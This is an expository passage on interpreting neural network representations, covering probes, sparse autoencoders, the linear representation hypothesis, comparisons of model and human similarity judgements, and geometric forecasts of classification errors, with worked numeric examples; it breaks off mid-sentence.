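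A probe may correctly identify a property that the network doesn't use. AlexNet's readout computes 1,000 logits from the 4,096 coordinates of the final embedding. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and 999 of these determine all the rest. Each difference is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the probabilities depend on at most 999 dimensions of the embedding. A step along any of the remaining 3,097 doesn't change them. If those dimensions encode whether a photograph was taken indoors, a probe can read that property with perfect accuracy even though it has no influence on the label at that stage.

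A researcher can check for this by splitting the probe's direction into the part that affects the logit differences and the part that doesn't. For a random direction, about 24% of the squared length (999/4,096) falls in the first part, so a share near that figure is no evidence that the readout uses the property. A higher share is some evidence that it does, but only an experiment that changes the embedding can confirm it.

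### Directions that nobody asked for

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. *The Story So Far* dates the first big breakthrough in finding concepts without such a list to 2023, when researchers stopped looking for one neuron per concept and looked for combinations. If neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 might mean "chair". The tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding h in two steps:

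- f = max(0, E·h + c) turns the embedding into a long list of feature strengths, often many times as long as h
- ĥ = D·f + b adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of D, in proportion to their strengths

Training adjusts all the constants to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …) over many inputs, with the columns of D held to length 1. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature strength so that most strengths end up at zero. Some versions instead keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. A researcher then names each feature as they would a neuron, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

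Suppose the available directions for the cat network are the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). One way to rebuild the cat photograph at (1.5, 1.0) exactly from two of these directions is to take 1.5 steps along the first axis and 1.0 along the second, for a total strength of 2.5. Another is to take 1.41 steps along the diagonal and 0.5 along the first axis, for a total of 1.91. The penalty favours the second way, which uses the diagonal, a direction a person might name "animal".

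Because the readout is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to a logit can be calculated separately:

| Features used | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (1.5) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Second axis (1.0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| *Total* | *4.0* | *3.5* |
| Diagonal (1.41) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First axis (0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *Total* | *4.0* | *3.5* |

In the first account, one feature favours cat, another favours dog, and the cat feature is stronger. In the second, one feature indicates that the photograph shows an animal, which doesn't help to choose between cat and dog, and a small extra feature favours cat. Both accounts are exact, but the network didn't compute either of them as such. The autoencoder uses the second because it scores better under the training rule, which is a reason to trust that account only if the network's own features are sparse.

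Sparse autoencoders have found features in vision models that few people would have thought to look for. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without category labels. They found that probes for object categories rely on "elsewhere" features, which fire all over an image except on the object. Someone who looked only at where such a feature fires might name it after the background. Probes for object outlines rely on edge features, and probes for depth rely on several visual cues that people also use.

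It is harder to establish how many of the features belong to the model rather than to the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from a language model, changing only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. The other features could still be real if each run finds a different part of a much larger set, but then no single run would give a complete list of the model's concepts.

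More worryingly, sparse autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights can get similar scores on the usual summary measures of reconstruction and interpretability to those fitted to trained models. Text has plenty of structure of its own, and random layers may preserve it, so an autoencoder can recover features of the text that researchers mistake for features of the model. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but finding a feature that fires for cats doesn't show that it is one of them. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network is an easy precaution.

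Cammarata objects to the whole approach because it studies an approximation when the original is available. If neurons already have readable meanings, the second network only adds errors. This argument is strongest for layers with a function such as ReLU, which makes the axes of single neurons special. It is weaker for the main embedding that a language model passes from layer to layer, because no such function fixes the axes there.

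### Is every concept a straight line?

Probes and sparse autoencoders both assume some version of the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, it holds that a layer has a fixed list of directions v₁, v₂, …, one per feature, and that every embedding is approximately

h(x) = b + z₁(x)·v₁ + z₂(x)·v₂ + …,

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in input x, and most strengths are zero. This makes two separate claims. Each feature varies along a single line, so that "more furry" always means farther along the same direction. And features combine by addition, so that adding fur has the same effect on the embedding of a cat as on the embedding of a slipper. A weaker form says only that many important features work this way.

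A successful probe doesn't confirm the second claim. Suppose that moving from indoor to outdoor photographs changes the average cat embedding by (−2, 0) and the average car embedding by (−2, 5). A probe that reads the first coordinate can detect the change perfectly for both. But the two steps are 68 degrees apart, so no single "outdoor" step can be added to every object's embedding. To test for such a step, a researcher has to measure it on one kind of object and check it on another. Similarly, if there is a single step for number, the step from one cat to two cats should match the step from one car to two cars.

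The first claim fails for features that run in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They also found evidence that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday then point in nearly opposite directions (about 154 degrees apart), so no fixed vector represents "one day later".

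A researcher using probes could easily report seven linear features for the days of the week and miss that they form one circular feature. Each day on the circle lies farthest out in its own direction, so a straight border can separate it from the other six, and all seven probes would succeed.

Whether the circle refutes the hypothesis depends on how strictly one takes it. If features may occupy a plane or a larger subspace, the circle fits, and the embedding can still be a sum of features. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, provide a counterexample even to this looser version. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a list of symbols. Some stored the symbols at different scales, much as 3.52 stores three digits in one number.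 No weighted sum can extract the 5 from 3.52, because one has to remove the 3 first. This is a toy task, and it doesn't show that large image models do the same.

Curved features should be common in vision, since many visual properties return to where they started. As a car turns through a full circle, any coordinate that changes smoothly must have the same value for some pair of opposite views, so one coordinate can't fully record the car's orientation. Hue has the same problem, which is why Gärdenfors represented it as a circle instead of a line. If the height of the sun also varies, the embeddings of a turning car can form a curved sheet.

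A sparse autoencoder covers such a shape with separate directions. If it uses one feature at a time to rebuild points on a circle of radius 1, eight evenly spaced features leave an error of up to 0.38, and 32 features reduce it to 0.10. A larger dictionary therefore yields more features, with names such as "car facing left" and "car facing slightly left". Each name may describe its examples accurately, but orientations have no natural divisions, so the number of features depends on dictionary size.

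Some researchers now look for small groups of dimensions instead of single directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam, describes a method that finds such groups without labels. In vision models, the method represents a rabbit with a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire also published an animation of a walking wolf in which the activations within one group move with the animal. This suggests the group tracks the wolf's parts and position as well as its identity, although one animation can't establish how often that happens. The name "wolf" applies to the group as a whole, and a researcher still has to work out which movements within it correspond to a raised paw or a turned head.

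## Comparing a model's layout of objects with human similarity judgements

Researchers can assess a layout without naming any of its dimensions by asking people which objects are alike and checking whether the model places the same objects close together. A match does not show that the model recognises a lizard for the same reasons a person would, because two systems can agree about which objects are alike and still rely on different features.

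### A comparison on four objects

Suppose ten people compare a dog, a lizard, a fern and a car. Each person sees all four possible sets of three and picks the odd one out in each. When the set is the dog, the lizard and the fern, picking the fern counts as a vote for the dog and the lizard as the most similar pair. Each pair appears in two sets, so it can get up to 20 votes. For the model, we run a photograph of each object through the network and measure the distances between the embeddings. Suppose the embeddings are (4, 3) for the dog, (1, 1) for the lizard, (1, 2) for the fern and (6, 2) for the car.

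| Pair | Votes out of 20 | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, lizard | 18 | 1 | 3.61 | 4 |
| Lizard, fern | 9 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Dog, fern | 6 | 3 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Dog, car | 4 | 4 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Fern, car | 2 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Lizard, car | 1 | 6 | 5.10 | 6 |

Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances directly. Votes and distances come in different units, so researchers usually correlate their ranks instead (Spearman's correlation). The squared differences between the ranks add up to 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 14. For n pairs the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (n(n² − 1)), which is 0.60 for the six pairs here. To test whether this could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the objects' names in one of the tables and count how often a shuffled version gives a correlation at least as high. Four objects allow only 24 arrangements, so even a perfect match would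 occur by chance once in 24 shuffles.

We can also use the model's distances to pick the odd one out in each set, by taking the closest pair and rejecting the third object. This matches the majority human choice in only one of the four sets (lizard, fern and car), which is worse than guessing. The rank correlation looks better because it also counts the car's large distance from the lizard and the fern, whereas the odd-one-out score depends only on which pair in a set is closest.

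Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, points out that large distances can count for too much. Once two points are far enough apart for a readout to distinguish them almost perfectly, extra distance makes little practical difference, yet the gap between 5.00 and 5.10 in the table counts as a full rank. Lin therefore sets all small distances to zero and all large ones to a common maximum, so that only the distances in between still vary. Lin reports that the altered tables identify brain regions and network layers as accurately as the original ones.

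### Millions of odd ones out

The largest collection of similarity judgements on sets of three objects uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published 4.70 million of these judgements, from more than 12,000 people, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets, too few to measure most similarities by counting votes. Researchers therefore give each object coordinates, fitted to predict people's individual choices, and calculate the similarities from those coordinates.

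In the fitted space, the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their coordinates. Softmax turns the three similarities in a set into the probability that people will judge each pair the most alike. Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal-related" and "green", and the dog is at (1.5, 0), the lizard at (1.5, 0.8) and the fern at (0, 1.5). The similarities are 2.25 for dog and lizard, 1.2 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. People should pick the fern as the odd one out 69% of the time, the dog 24% and the lizard 7%.

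Rotating the whole space leaves every dot product the same, so the judgements alone don't determine the axes. The fitting method rules out most rotations because it requires non-negative coordinates and favours zeros. People can often name the resulting axes. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes an embedding with 66 dimensions fitted to the 4.7 million judgements. Some dimensions are perceptual, such as "red" and "round", and others are conceptual, such as "animal-related".

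Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this procedure to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network's embeddings and fitted dimensions to them. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, though these numbers depend on the fitting, since the same human judgements gave 66 elsewhere. The similarity matrices for the network and for people correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other.

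The dimensions show differences that the correlation does not. The network's dimensions mostly reflected visual properties, while people's mostly reflected what an object is or what it is for. Mahner and colleagues also found sets of three objects for which people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. For example, people might pair a dog with a lizard because both are animals, while a network pairs them because both are brown. This counts as agreement in the odd-one-out score, but the agreement would probably disappear if the lizard were bright green.

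The visual bias may be specific to networks trained the way VGG-16 was. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, but its training images and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects, which don't look alike.

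The same study found that a linear map fitted to one set of human similarity judgements also substantially improved agreement with two other sets. Much of the structure people use was therefore already in the embeddings but wrongly weighted. As in the rescaled cat network, though, the readout can compensate for such a map, so a model can agree more closely with human similarity judgements without changing any of its labels.

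The human layout also depends on what people are asked to compare. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026), separate groups of people judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by function, or by where one would find them. The researchers built a different similarity model from each group's answers. A candle could go with a torch when people judge by function, and with a birthday cake when they judge by location. Without an instruction, people choose what to compare, and the resulting table averages over their choices.

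### Retraining models towards human similarity

Vision models tend to place closely related things, such as breeds of dog, more sensibly than they place broad groups. In ViT-B, a widely used image classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, retrained ViT-B and several other models to correct this. *Nature* published the work in November 2025. The method has three stages:

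1. They took a large image model, SigLIP-So400m, and fitted a linear map to its embeddings so that they predicted the THINGS judgements, including how divided people were. A penalty kept the map close to a uniform scaling, which preserved most near neighbours.
2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through this "teacher", grouped them into broad clusters, and drew sets of three with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each pair a probability of being the most alike.
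3. They adjusted the weights of the other models, the "students", until their embeddings gave similar probabilities. Another penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.

If the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the student's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, training minimises

p₁·log(p₁/q₁) + p₂·log(p₂/q₂) + p₃·log(p₃/q₃).

This divergence is zero when the teacher and student agree. If the teacher gives 80% to the pair dog and lizard, 15% to lizard and fern and 5% to dog and fern, and the student gives them 20%, 70% and 10%, it is 0.84. The students learned from the teacher's imitation of people instead of from the human judgements. The teacher imitated people well, predicting 61.7% of their choices on test data. Guessing would get 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits accuracy to about 66.7%.

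In the four-object example, moving only the lizard, from (1, 1) to (3, 4), puts it next to the dog. The rank correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.77, and the model agrees with people on three sets instead of one. To test whether real models had improved in this way, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of set.

| Kind of set | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
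|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three images from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two images from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models seem to outdo people in the first row because of how the researchers measured agreement. They compared each person with the majority of the others, and each model with the majority of everyone. If 62% of people give the majority answer on every set, a model that always gives it scores 100%. The retrained models therefore match the majority answer more often than a typical person does, but they may still have more to learn about human similarity judgements.

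Retraining also made the models' uncertainty correspond more closely to how long people took to answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the three pairs. For sets of broadly different objects, its correlation with response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. In another test, they used sets on which a retrained model disagreed with a control that lacked the human alignment. Every participant agreed with the human-aligned model more often than with the control.

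The retrained models also did better on other tasks. Across ten image collections and four models, a probe trained on a single labelled photograph per category became more accurate in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on the Pets collection rose 2.7-fold. All the models improved on BREEDS, where the test photographs come from different subgroups of a category than the training photographs. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

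These gains suggest that the layout affects what a new readout can learn from a few examples. If a model places lizards among plants, a single photograph of a lizard is a poor example for learning the category "animal". There is weaker evidence that the human judgements caused the gains. Learning from a large teacher may also have contributed, and retraining changed weights throughout each student, which could have affected more than the layout.

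A model doesn't seem to need human-like broad groups to name objects correctly. Before retraining, ViT-B agreed with people on only 36% of the sets with broadly different objects, barely better than guessing. On sets that crossed a category border, ordinary classifiers like ViT-B already agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. As with the landscapes with and without a tiger, a model can tell lizards from ferns if there is a border between them, however close together they lie. Muttenthaler and colleagues also doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable, because human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions and may differ between cultures.

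### Expert categories in a language model

Researchers can use the same method on text, with experts' knowledge as the reference. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) took posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health, such as depression and anxiety, and 11 about other topics, such as personal finance and fitness. Annotators recorded which symptoms belonged to each community. The expert distance between two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. If one has low mood, poor sleep and worry, and the other has poor sleep, worry and panic, they share two of four symptoms, so the distance is 0.5.

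Zhu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and measured the cosine distances between these averages. They used the 0.6-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a language model that turns texts into points. They then trained both models to identify which community a post came from, without giving them the symptom lists, and measured the distances again. The table gives the rank correlations between the models' distances and the expert distances.

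| Communities compared | 0.6 billion, before | 0.6 billion, after | 4 billion, before | 4 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 17 on mental health | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The figures in the first row are higher but less informative. Communities on finance or fitness have no symptoms in the expert table, so a model can score well just by separating mental health from everything else. A table that records only this division correlates with the expert table at 0.71. The second row excludes that shortcut and gives better evidence of finer structure, but it is less precise because it has only 17 categories. The 95% interval for the figure of 0.54 runs from 0.40 to 0.66.

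Communities with similar symptoms may also discuss similar topics. When Zhu and colleagues controlled for topics, the correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.49. Controlling for emotional tone made little difference. The figures with these controls appear to cover all 28 communities, so the remaining correlations may still partly reflect the broad division.

Because the models learned only community names, their improvement after training suggests that the language differences that help identify a community are related to symptoms. But people in two communities may use the same phrases because they have the same symptoms, and a model can group the communities by those phrases alone. It would then reproduce part of the experts' table without using the experts' criteria. Zhu and colleagues therefore claim only a partial match with a reference table, and caution that the communities are not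 groups of diagnosed patients.

### Features that take up too much of the space

More generally, distances don't equally reflect everything a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which the researchers knew what the network had to compute. The researchers trained a small network on lists of zeros and ones to answer two yes-or-no questions about each list. The easy question required only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear combination. The network answered both perfectly on new lists. In the layer just before the readout, the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard answer for about 5%, although the readout used each to answer one question.

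Suppose a network places each photograph at (3c, a), where c is 1 if the picture is mostly green and −1 if it isn't, and a is 1 if the object is alive and −1 if it isn't. One readout uses the sign of the first coordinate to answer "is it green?", and another uses the sign of the second to answer "is it alive?". Both are always right. Compare this network with one that records only colour, at (3c, 0), and one that records only whether the object is alive, at (0, a). With one photograph of each of the four kinds, the distances are:

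| The two photographs differ in | Network with both | Colour only | Alive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive or not | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Colour | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6.32 | 6 | 2 |

Each row contains two pairs of photographs. Across all six pairs, the first network's distances correlate at 0.998 with the colour network's and at −0.44 with the other network's. A researcher who had only these distances would conclude that the first network sorts photographs by colour and would miss half of what it does.

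Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard answer looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier questions about the same inputs.

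This bias arises partly because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned early get more of the variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Features that are common in the training data also get more of the variance. In addition, a network can compute a hard feature in several different ways, as in the XOR networks, and a network that mixes these solutions spreads the feature over many dimensions. The bias persisted under several training methods, and it also occurs in convolutional networks and in transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

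Colour and texture may be easier for VGG-16 to compute than whether something is a tool, so they could dominate its similarity matrix even if the readout relied just as much on harder features. The finding that the network's similarities are mostly visual would still hold, but it wouldn't show that its category judgements are equally visual. A high correlation between a model's similarities and people's could also come mainly from easy features that almost any system would learn from photographs.

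In the extreme case, the layout reveals almost nothing about the computation. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, which decrypts to the correct intermediate result. The calculation is systematic, but simple readouts can't extract anything useful from these numbers. Such encryption is slow, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that efficiency may push brains and trained networks towards more readable layouts. They stress that the easy features are real causes of the network's behaviour. An analysis of distances may therefore find some real causes but miss others.

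### What a similar layout guarantees

Similar layouts do set limits on how differently two systems can behave under simple readouts. As well as linking a popular similarity score to the average agreement of probes, Harvey and colleagues proved a result about the Procrustes distance, P. It measures how far apart two layouts remain after one of them has undergone whatever rotation and mirroring makes it fit the other best. With both layouts scaled to the same total size, P runs from 0 to 1.41. Let D be the average squared difference between the outputs of the best probes on the two layouts, with a penalty on large weights, over many random tasks. Then

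P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is at least 2 and measures how many dimensions the difference between the two similarity matrices occupies.

If P is 0.1, D can be at most 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 2, so two layouts that almost coincide must support almost the same probes on average. But layouts with quite different shapes can also support similar probes, since D can be as low as 0.02 when P is 1 and R is 50.

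But features with a lot of variance dominate the average. For the network that records both colour and life and the one that records only colour, D is also 0.02, and P is 0.32. Measured by D, the two are nearly interchangeable, although only one contains any information about whether an object is alive. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare two systems on a fixed task instead of averaging over random ones. If the task is to tell living things from the rest, a probe on the network that records both features is always right, while a probe on the colour-only network does no better than chance.

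## Forecasting errors from the layout of the classes

Error rates are a stricter test of the geometric account than similarity judgements, which have no correct answer. Anyone with labelled photographs can count how often a network mistakes a leopard for something else. If the layout of the class clouds matters, researchers should be able to use it to predict which categories a network will often get wrong, and perhaps how well it will handle things outside its training.

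### When the clouds shrink to points

Engineers often keep training a network after it already classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the final embeddings then approach a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

- the points of each class draw together until they almost coincide with their centroid
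- the centroids move as far apart as they can, with the same distance and angle between every pair
- the readout's weights for each class line up with that class's centroid
- the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centroid

With three classes, the centroids form an equilateral triangle, and their directions from the middle are 120 degrees apart. With P classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(P − 1), so with 1,000 classes the angle is just over 90 degrees.

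In the worked example, the cat photograph at (1.3, 1.0) was closest to the dog centroid, although the network classified it as a cat. Neural collapse removes such conflicts, so an explanation by nearest prototype becomes exact. But a fully collapsed layout can't be used to forecast errors, because every class is equally far from every other. We can't tell from the layout whether the network will confuse cats with dogs more often than with cars.

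Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then grow gradually. The pattern also describes training images, and new images can behave differently. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to test images in a small image classifier (a ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10. In several other settings, networks with stronger collapse on the training images did worse on new images or new tasks. To forecast errors, researchers have to study the spread that remains inside the clouds.

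### The leopard's rivals

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, measured this spread in 36 trained models for images, sound and language. Their main example is DINOv3 7B, a 7-billion-parameter image model trained on images without category labels. They used it to turn ImageNet's photographs, about 1,300 in each of 1,000 categories, into points with 4,096 coordinates.

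They first shifted and scaled each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole collection. This undoes the kind of rescaling that changed the cat photograph's nearest neighbour, because multiplying a coordinate by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10.

DINOv3 has no readout for ImageNet's categories, so Avidan and colleagues classified the points with centroids. They scaled each class centroid to length 1, took the dot product of a photograph's point with each of the 1,000 centroids, and predicted the class with the highest score. They left the photograph being scored out of its own class's average so that it couldn't pull the centroid towards itself. This classifier gets 85.5% of the photographs right.

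The size of a class cloud explains only part of the difference between easy and hard classes. Avidan and colleagues define the radius R as the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a class's photographs from their centroid, divided by the centroid's distance from the origin. In DINOv3 7B, R ranges from 0.4 to 4.3, and classes with larger clouds tend to have lower accuracy. But among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy varies from 61.8% to 99.6%.

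None of these radii would cause errors if the clouds spread evenly in all directions. With the centroid's distance from the origin as the unit of length, a cloud with a radius of 4.3 has a standard deviation of only 4.3/√4096 = 0.07 in any one direction, while its photographs score on average 1 higher for their own class than for a class at right angles to it. Errors would start to appear only at a radius of roughly 20.

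To test whether the direction of the spread was responsible, Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated each class cloud about its own centroid. This changed only the direction of the spread and preserved the centroids, the radii and all distances between photographs of the same class. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, and in the other models it also reached 100% or came very close.

The test shows that the width of the clouds and the closeness of their centroids aren't enough to produce the errors, because accuracy was perfect after the rotation even though both stayed the same. Perfect accuracy is expected from clouds of this size with random orientations in 4,096 dimensions. The test doesn't offer a way to improve the classifier, because choosing the right rotation for a photograph requires knowing its class. It also moves stored points, unlike experiments that change the embedding inside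 a running model.

In the unrotated clouds, much of the harmful spread points towards a few other centroids, which Avidan and colleagues call rivals. The five strongest rivals of "leopard" are snow leopard, jaguar, cheetah, impala and tusker. The first three are cats that look like leopards. The impala is an antelope, and a tusker is an animal with large tusks, such as an elephant. Leopard photographs probably vary towards these last two classes because the animals share a landscape. Similarly, "stage" is a rival of "flute", and "plate" is a rival of "king crab".

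A list of rival categories therefore suggests which photographs the model might misclassify, such as one of a distant leopard in open grassland. But a person still has to guess what the leopard photographs share with those categories, and would have to change the background of a photograph to confirm the guess.

Few rivals matter for each class. With DINOv3 7B, a classifier that chooses only between the true class and its six strongest rivals is at most 3 percentage points more accurate than on the full 1,000-way task. The difference is at most 2 points with 12 rivals and 1 point with 37. On average, the same rival is the highest-scoring wrong answer for more than half of a class's photographs. DINOv3 7B is a favourable case, since the median number of rivals needed to come within 3 points is 20 across all 36 models.

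Spread predicts which classes a network will confuse somewhat better than the closeness of their centroids, which is the most obvious geometric predictor and also works. Across the models, coming within 1 point of the full accuracy takes a median of 54 rivals when they are ranked by spread and 87 when they are ranked by centroid closeness. Coming within 5 points takes a median of 14 with either ranking.

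### From spread to accuracy

Avidan and colleagues also derived a formula for the accuracy of each class. They divide all scores by the length of the true class's centroid, so photographs of leopards score 1 on average for "leopard" and g_μ on average for a rival class μ, where g_μ is the cosine similarity between the two centroids. The scores of individual photographs vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of R·σ_k for the true class k and R·σ_μ for the rival. The squares of σ_k and σ_μ are the fractions of the cloud's total variance along the two centroids.

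Now suppose that all scores follow bell curves, and that a photograph's score for its true class is z standard deviations from the average. The accuracy is the average, over all values of z, of the product over all rivals of

Φ( [ (1 − g_μ) + R·(σ_k − ρ_μ·σ_μ)·z ] / [ R·σ_μ·√(1 − ρ_μ²) ] ).

The parts have the following meanings:

- 1 − g_μ is the average lead over the rival, which shrinks as the centroids get closer in direction.
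- R·(σ_k − ρ_μ·σ_μ)·z is how much this photograph's lead differs from the average. The correlation ρ_μ accounts for photographs that score high (or low) for both classes at once.
- R·σ_μ·√(1 − ρ_μ²) is how much the rival's score still varies once the score for the true class is known.
- Φ converts the lead, measured in units of that remaining variation, into the probability that the rival stays behind. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

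Multiplying these probabilities treats the rivals as independent once z is fixed, which is a simplification. Avidan and colleagues use the 20 strongest rivals of each class, because adding more makes little difference.

Suppose the leopard cloud has a radius of 1.5 and σ_k = 0.24, and there are three rivals (snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah), each with σ_μ = 0.12, g_μ = 0.29 and ρ_μ = 0. The example is invented, but these values are close to typical ones for DINOv3 7B and its strongest rivals. The leopard score then averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and each rival's score averages 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.18.

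| Photograph | Leopard score | Beats one given rival | Beats all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (z = 0) | 1.00 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One standard deviation below (z = −1) | 0.64 | 97% | 92% |
| Two standard deviations below (z = −2) | 0.28 | 48% | 11% |

Accuracy is about 93% averaged over all photographs, and almost all the errors come from photographs with unusually low leopard scores. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, as it roughly is after a random rotation, every score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A rival would then almost never overcome the average lead of 0.71.

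The formula also gives reason to doubt Avidan and colleagues' suggestion that training could encourage spread along the true centroid. They base it on the 93% of classes whose photographs vary more along their own centroid than along any rival's. Accuracy averages 87.4% in these classes and 60.1% in the rest. But in the leopard example, halving σ_k raises accuracy from 93% to about 99%, while halving the spread towards all three rivals raises it only to about 96%. Spread along a class's own centroid lowers some photographs' scores as well as raising others. The classes with the higher average accuracy probably do better because their photographs vary little towards rivals.

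### How much the formula predicts

For DINOv3 7B, the predicted and actual accuracies of the 1,000 classes correlate at 0.951, and the predictions are typically off by about 4 percentage points. The correlation is above 0.93 in all 36 models, and the typical error averages about 6 points across them.

Part of this agreement comes from fitting the formula to the accuracies it is meant to predict. Real scores reach extreme values more often than they would under a bell curve, so the unadjusted formula predicts accuracies that are about 6 points too high on average. To correct this, Avidan and colleagues multiply every radius in a model by the same constant, chosen to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual accuracies. The constant is 1.316 for DINOv3 7B.

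The overall accuracy is therefore fitted for each model. But a single constant has little effect on which of the 1,000 classes are predicted to be hard, so the correlation is better evidence for the theory than the small average error. The constant tends to be larger in models whose scores have more extreme values (correlation 0.90). Someone might be able to estimate it without counting errors, but the published predictions use the fitted values.

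The other inputs, R, σ, g and ρ, are averages and spreads of the classifier's scores on labelled photographs, and anyone who has those scores could count the errors directly. The formula therefore summarises the scores rather than forecasting errors in the usual sense. With 20 rivals, it needs 62 numbers per class instead of 1,000 scores for each of 1,300 photographs. A reader can see from these numbers why leopards are harder to recognise than some other class, for example because leopard photographs vary strongly towards jaguars.

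The formula also predicts accuracy only for a class as a whole. If it predicts 93% for leopards, the only way to find the 7% of photographs that will be misclassified is to run the classifier on each one.

The predictions are for the centroid classifier rather than an ordinary trained readout. When Avidan and colleagues trained a readout on the DINOv3 7B embeddings, it scored 3.0 points higher than the centroid classifier, and the two methods' accuracies for individual classes correlated at 0.839. In language models that fill in a missing word, the gap was about 12 points and the correlation only 0.58. A theory that fits the centroid classifier well can therefore be less informative about these language models' usual judgements.

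More accurate models can have looser clouds. When Qwen3 language models predicted the next word of a children's story from 320 candidates, accuracy rose from 41% in the smallest model to 57% in the largest, while the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. In the DINOv3 family, accuracy rose from 71% in the smallest transformer to 86% in the largest, while the cosine similarity between a class's centroid and that of its strongest rival fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

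### Forecasting how well a model learns new categories

A network that sorts images well into the categories it was trained on may still be a poor starting point for learning others. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast this using only images from the familiar categories. They compare their approach to the way doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone knew in detail how it contributes.

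Their measures come from a theory of how easily a straight border can separate class clouds. Take two clouds, project them onto a random subspace with n dimensions, and check whether a straight border still separates them. Let N be the smallest n for which this works at least half the time. For P classes,

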